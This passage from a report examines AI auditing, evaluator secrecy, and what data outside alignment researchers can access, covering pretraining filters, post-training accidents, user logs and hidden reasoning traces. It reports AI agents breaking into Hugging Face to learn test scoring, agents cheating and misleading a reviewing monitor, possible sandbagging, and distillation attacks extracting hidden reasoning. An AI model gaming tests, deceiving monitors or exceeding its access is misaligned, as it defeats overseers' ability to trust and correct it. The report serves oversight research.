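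Search results can leak secrets too. If auditors could search for any phrase, they could find out whether the dataset included a particular book or a particular company's emails. One defence, known as differential privacy, is to add a random number to each count. If the true count is 412 and the random number is typically about plus or minus 10, the auditor still learns that roughly 400 documents matched, but can't tell whether any particular document is in the dataset.

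The claim in this example is that no dangerous documents remain, but with that much noise an auditor couldn't tell zero from five. An audit can't both keep each document private and prove that a document is absent. The auditor would need exact answers about the dangerous material but could accept noisy ones about everything else.

These methods are best suited to questions that an auditor can write down in advance. They are less suited to browsing internal documents for anything odd, and METR's assessment depended heavily on staff who could explain what the figures meant.

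### Why evaluators keep secrets too

Auditors who want developers to be open usually keep their own test questions secret, because a model can score higher by memorising leaked answers. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 percent of a 200-question test without having seen it. If 50 of the questions and their answers get into its training data and it memorises them, it will answer all 50 correctly, along with 60 percent of the other 150. Its score will rise to 70 percent, although its ability hasn't changed.

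Scores on tests for dangerous abilities can be misleadingly low. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on those alone, making the model look safer than it was. This might happen without intent to cheat. Cotra notes that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to game them.

AI agents have also begun to seek out this information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Evaluators therefore have to protect their scoring rules as well as their questions, including from the systems they test.

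Keeping an evaluator's test questions secret makes oversight more reliable, but it has some of the same drawbacks as a developer's secrecy. If 10 of the 200 answers in the scoring key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95 percent, and outsiders can't find the errors. A second evaluator could check the questions in confidence. The original evaluator could also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so that anyone can check whether past results were sound.

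Computer security researchers already do something similar, as Hall, Mundahl and Park describe. They tell a company privately about a flaw in its software, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Delayed publication might also suit the redacted parts of METR's assessment. Research methods that give Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 could be common knowledge a year or two later, and publishing the evidence then would let others judge how well METR had interpreted it.

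## Can alignment researchers get the data they need?

Auditors can see some of a developer's secrets under contract, but many alignment researchers work at universities and non-profits that have no such contract. The data they need depends on their research question.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent approves a bad claim because the customer kept insisting. Researchers call this tendency to give in to people sycophancy. They would need four kinds of data to explain it fully.

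| Data | Question it helps answer | Who has it | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Did the model pick up the habit from something it read? | The developer | Public web archives and a few complete open corpora |
| Post-training data | Did training reward giving in? | The developer | The data behind a few open models |
| Records of real use | How often does this happen to real customers? | The developer or its customer | Small collections of chats, and incidents that reach the press |
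| Reasoning traces | Did the model recognise that the claim was bad? | The developer | Summaries from leading closed models, full traces from open ones |

### Where a behaviour came from

Outsiders can get pre-training text more easily than other kinds of training data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it uses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute released the exact tokens used to train its Olmo 3 base models and a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text.

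*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding the source of an answer in such a corpus. The tool highlights each stretch of the answer that also appears in the training data and shows the matching documents. For one Olmo 2 model, it searches data from every stage of training, a total of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

A match in the training data shows where the model could have got a phrase, but not why it behaves as it does. If the insurer's agent learned to give in by training on thousands of stories about obliging assistants, its answer might not match any of them. To test whether some text caused a behavior, researchers have to train one model with the text and another without it.

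O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. The filtered models had little knowledge of the dangerous topics but did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests.

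O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous facts included in the prompt. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran a good filter has therefore learned something useful about safety, as long as the model can't look up what the filter removed.

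Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same approach to test whether models behave badly because they were trained on text about AI behaving badly. They gave models of the same size thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that text and adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1 percent of the training data, reduced it to 9 percent.

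The rate also fell on questions that the made-up documents didn't cover, from 40 to 6 percent. Most of the improvement lasted through post-training. But the scenarios measure what a small model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what an agent does when handling an insurer's money.

These experiments need computing power as well as data. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip to train each model. The formula C = 6ND, which counts six operations per parameter per training token, gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for each one, or about 1/22,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4. If xAI published its whole dataset, outsiders could search it but couldn't afford to retrain Grok 4 without the suspicious parts.

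Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by changing only the last tenth of the base model's training. An outside team could run that kind of experiment on a developer's nearly finished model, which may be cheaper, but the developer would have to provide the model.

### What training rewarded

Much post-training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Developers choose the pairs to teach a particular behavior, but models often learn others too. If the preferred answers are also more flattering, for example, a model may learn to flatter.

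Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such accidents in Dolci, the open preference data behind Olmo 3. They used interpretability tools, which identify concepts in a model's internal activity, to list how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones. They found that training on Dolci made a model easier to trick into answering harmful requests.

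To test their methods, the researchers also rewrote 5 percent of the training examples to teach the model habits such as overconfidence. The model acquired each habit, and most of their corrections greatly reduced it. Nobody outside the leading companies can run this kind of check on the training data for ChatGPT or Claude.

OpenAI's investigation of a harmless habit in its models illustrates the kind of data outsiders lack. From late 2025, the models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

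OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train a later model.

Users noticed the goblins without special access. A researcher could also have found the link to the Nerdy personality by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without it. But only OpenAI could find the reward that caused the habit. The effects of a reward for soothing angry customers might spread in the same way, and the insurer would see only the approved claims.

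Scarcity gives developers a reason to hide some post-training data, because it includes expert demonstrations that they pay a lot for. But scarcity doesn't explain all the secrecy, since developers can share some training details without revealing experts' work. OpenAI, for example, designed the Nerdy reward itself and gave away no expert's work by describing it.

### What happens after release

Some problems are so rare that researchers need a very large number of real conversations to study them. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that grouped and summarised them to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that might give people false beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements and personal decisions to the model.

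The most common severe problem, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, was a risk of false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Developers use human feedback in training, so they could end up rewarding behaviour they want to prevent.

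If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a university team that had collected 1,000 donated conversations instead would have a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no severe cases. In 1.5 million conversations, it could expect to find about 1,500. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic and two worked elsewhere, so outsiders can take part in such research if the company agrees.

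In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the generative AI research that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among the 9,439 they collected. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while universities did much more of the influential work on bias.

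Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risky uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers covered any of them. About 22 papers dealt with AI's influence on human behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues think one reason is that only companies have the user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results that such research needs. That is probably true for a question like how often chatbots encourage delusions. But companies have all this data and still published a smaller share of papers on these topics than universities did, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. University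 researchers can study some topics without company data, for instance by asking doctors to use a chatbot on practice cases.

Their keyword search would also have missed papers that used different terms, and it ended before Sharma and colleagues published unflattering findings about Anthropic's own product. Still, Anthropic could decide whether that research happened. A university that suspected a similar problem in another company's chatbot would have to ask that company for its logs.

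Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited, privacy-protected samples and let accredited auditors see more in confidence, while regulators could demand the rest. They also want legal protection for companies that share data. Their plan wouldn't help with conversations covered by zero data retention, since companies don't store them.

### Why developers hide reasoning traces

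A model's reasoning trace may show a plan that isn't visible in its finished work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented ways to make other models safer, and an AI monitor checked the agents' work, including their reasoning, for signs of cheating. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts.

In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In eight, the agent tried to mislead the software that reviewed its proposals. One agent planned to include a banned kind of training example and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern." A reader who saw only the finished proposal might have accepted that defence.

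OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful. Korbak and Balesni are two of the three researchers whom OpenAI later fired. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models it tested before release.

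The leading developers no longer let customers read their models' raw reasoning traces. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that OpenAI treats the traces as meant for monitoring, not for users, Google provides summaries, and Anthropic controls what Claude reveals.

An important reason companies hide reasoning traces is that rivals can train on them. Suppose a model checks claims for fraud. A rival that copies only its final answer can teach another model that a claim is fraudulent, but copying the trace can also teach that model which dates to compare and when to doubt an invoice. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested this by training models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

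Developers say that competitors are already trying to collect traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone.

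OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described another attempt in September 2026. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

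OpenAI quickly got better at protecting its models' reasoning. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. A safety researcher who tried the same methods would now almost always fail too. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters had often posed as such users, and honest researchers have to go through the same checks.

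### Other reasons for hiding them

Developers also have safety reasons for hiding traces:

- *Dangerous details.* OpenAI says that a trace can reveal information the model left out of its final answer. A model that refuses to explain an attack may have worked out part of it first.
- *Copies without safeguards.* The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that a rival may reproduce a model's abilities but not its safety measures. The forum is an industry body, so its members benefit commercially from the same restrictions.
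- *Cyberattacks and national security.* OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes both part of its case for protecting exact traces.

Hiding traces from customers might even keep the traces accurate. A developer that showed customers every trace would be tempted to train its models to write presentable ones, and an agent that had learned not to write "I can defend it" might cheat just as often.

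These are good reasons not to show raw traces to everyone, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a few vetted researchers with good security. O'Shei objects to withholding them from customers, who pay for the traces and may need them to stop an agent before it does something destructive.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, propose rewriting reasoning traces so that people can still follow the argument but the traces are less useful for training models. They remove the model's remarks to itself and change the order of its intermediate conclusions. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 on a mathematics competition after training on the original traces and 46.88 after training on the rewritten ones.

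A rival would still learn a lot from the rewritten version, but safety researchers might lose what they most need, because the rewriting could remove remarks such as "it's just a lottery".

Of the four kinds of data, reasoning traces provide the best evidence that data's value for training leads directly to secrecy. Developers say they hide traces partly to stop others from training on them, and researchers see less as a result. But traces are machine-generated, so a shortage of human text isn't the direct cause. It may contribute by making good machine-generated examples more valuable. Rivals would probably still want the traces even if human text were plentiful, because copying a leading model's methods is cheaper than developing them.

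### Whether open models are enough

Researchers who can't study ChatGPT or Claude in detail can study open models instead. Such research has already corrected at least one common belief. Many people attribute sycophancy to post-training, because post-training rewards answers users like. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested this on 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pre-training to release. They gave each version a moral question and an answer it had supposedly given, then had a user disagree.

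Most of the models already tended to give in to opposing opinions before post-training. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, an opposing opinion initially raised the chance that the model would change its answer by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. That gap grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just after the Allen Institute had added material containing instructions. Huang and Cai could connect the increase to the new material because the institute had published both the data and the intermediate versions of the model.

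Huang and Cai's other main finding is that two models may give in to pressure equally often but on different questions, which limits how far open models can stand in for closed ones. They tried to predict which questions would make one Tülu 3 model give in. Using an earlier version of the same model, saved after preference training, removed 85 percent of the prediction error left after accounting for the model's behaviour without pressure. Using a different model built from the same base removed only 19 percent. A researcher could therefore learn from Olmo how sycophancy develops, but would need Claude, and preferably its earlier versions, to find out which questions Claude gets wrong under pressure.

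Open models are more promising for finding remedies. Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents ten known failures to fix in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the user wanted). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and built on one another's results.

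The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests they hadn't seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. That comparison favoured the agents, since they could test and revise about 150 methods, while each researcher submitted an idea and couldn't improve it. But the agents needed no secret data. Most of their methods trained a model on its own answers, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger one.

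A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 100 times as large as any of those small targets. Chen and colleagues also got good results on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it produced roughly 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on them scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

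This is the best evidence so far that research methods developed on open models can work on a leading closed one. It also means that researchers can find useful fixes even when they are short of private data. But an outside team couldn't have run the last experiment, because only Anthropic had the early version of Opus. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they measured only the ten failures they had tried to fix.

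Outside researchers also have to choose between open models that come with their training data, such as Olmo 3, and the most capable open models, which generally don't. The most capable ones do let researchers read full reasoning traces. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends significantly on what they extract from American models. If so, better defences against copying could leave outside researchers with weaker open models to study.

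The biggest gap is in data on failures that small models can't produce. Chen and colleagues expect some of these failures to appear only when capable agents work for days, and their method requires a test for a failure before researchers can search for a remedy. A team with a 2-billion-parameter model can study why it flatters people, but it can't recreate an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, where large numbers of capable agents worked together. To investigate that break-in, researchers need the developer's records of what the agents did and wrote.
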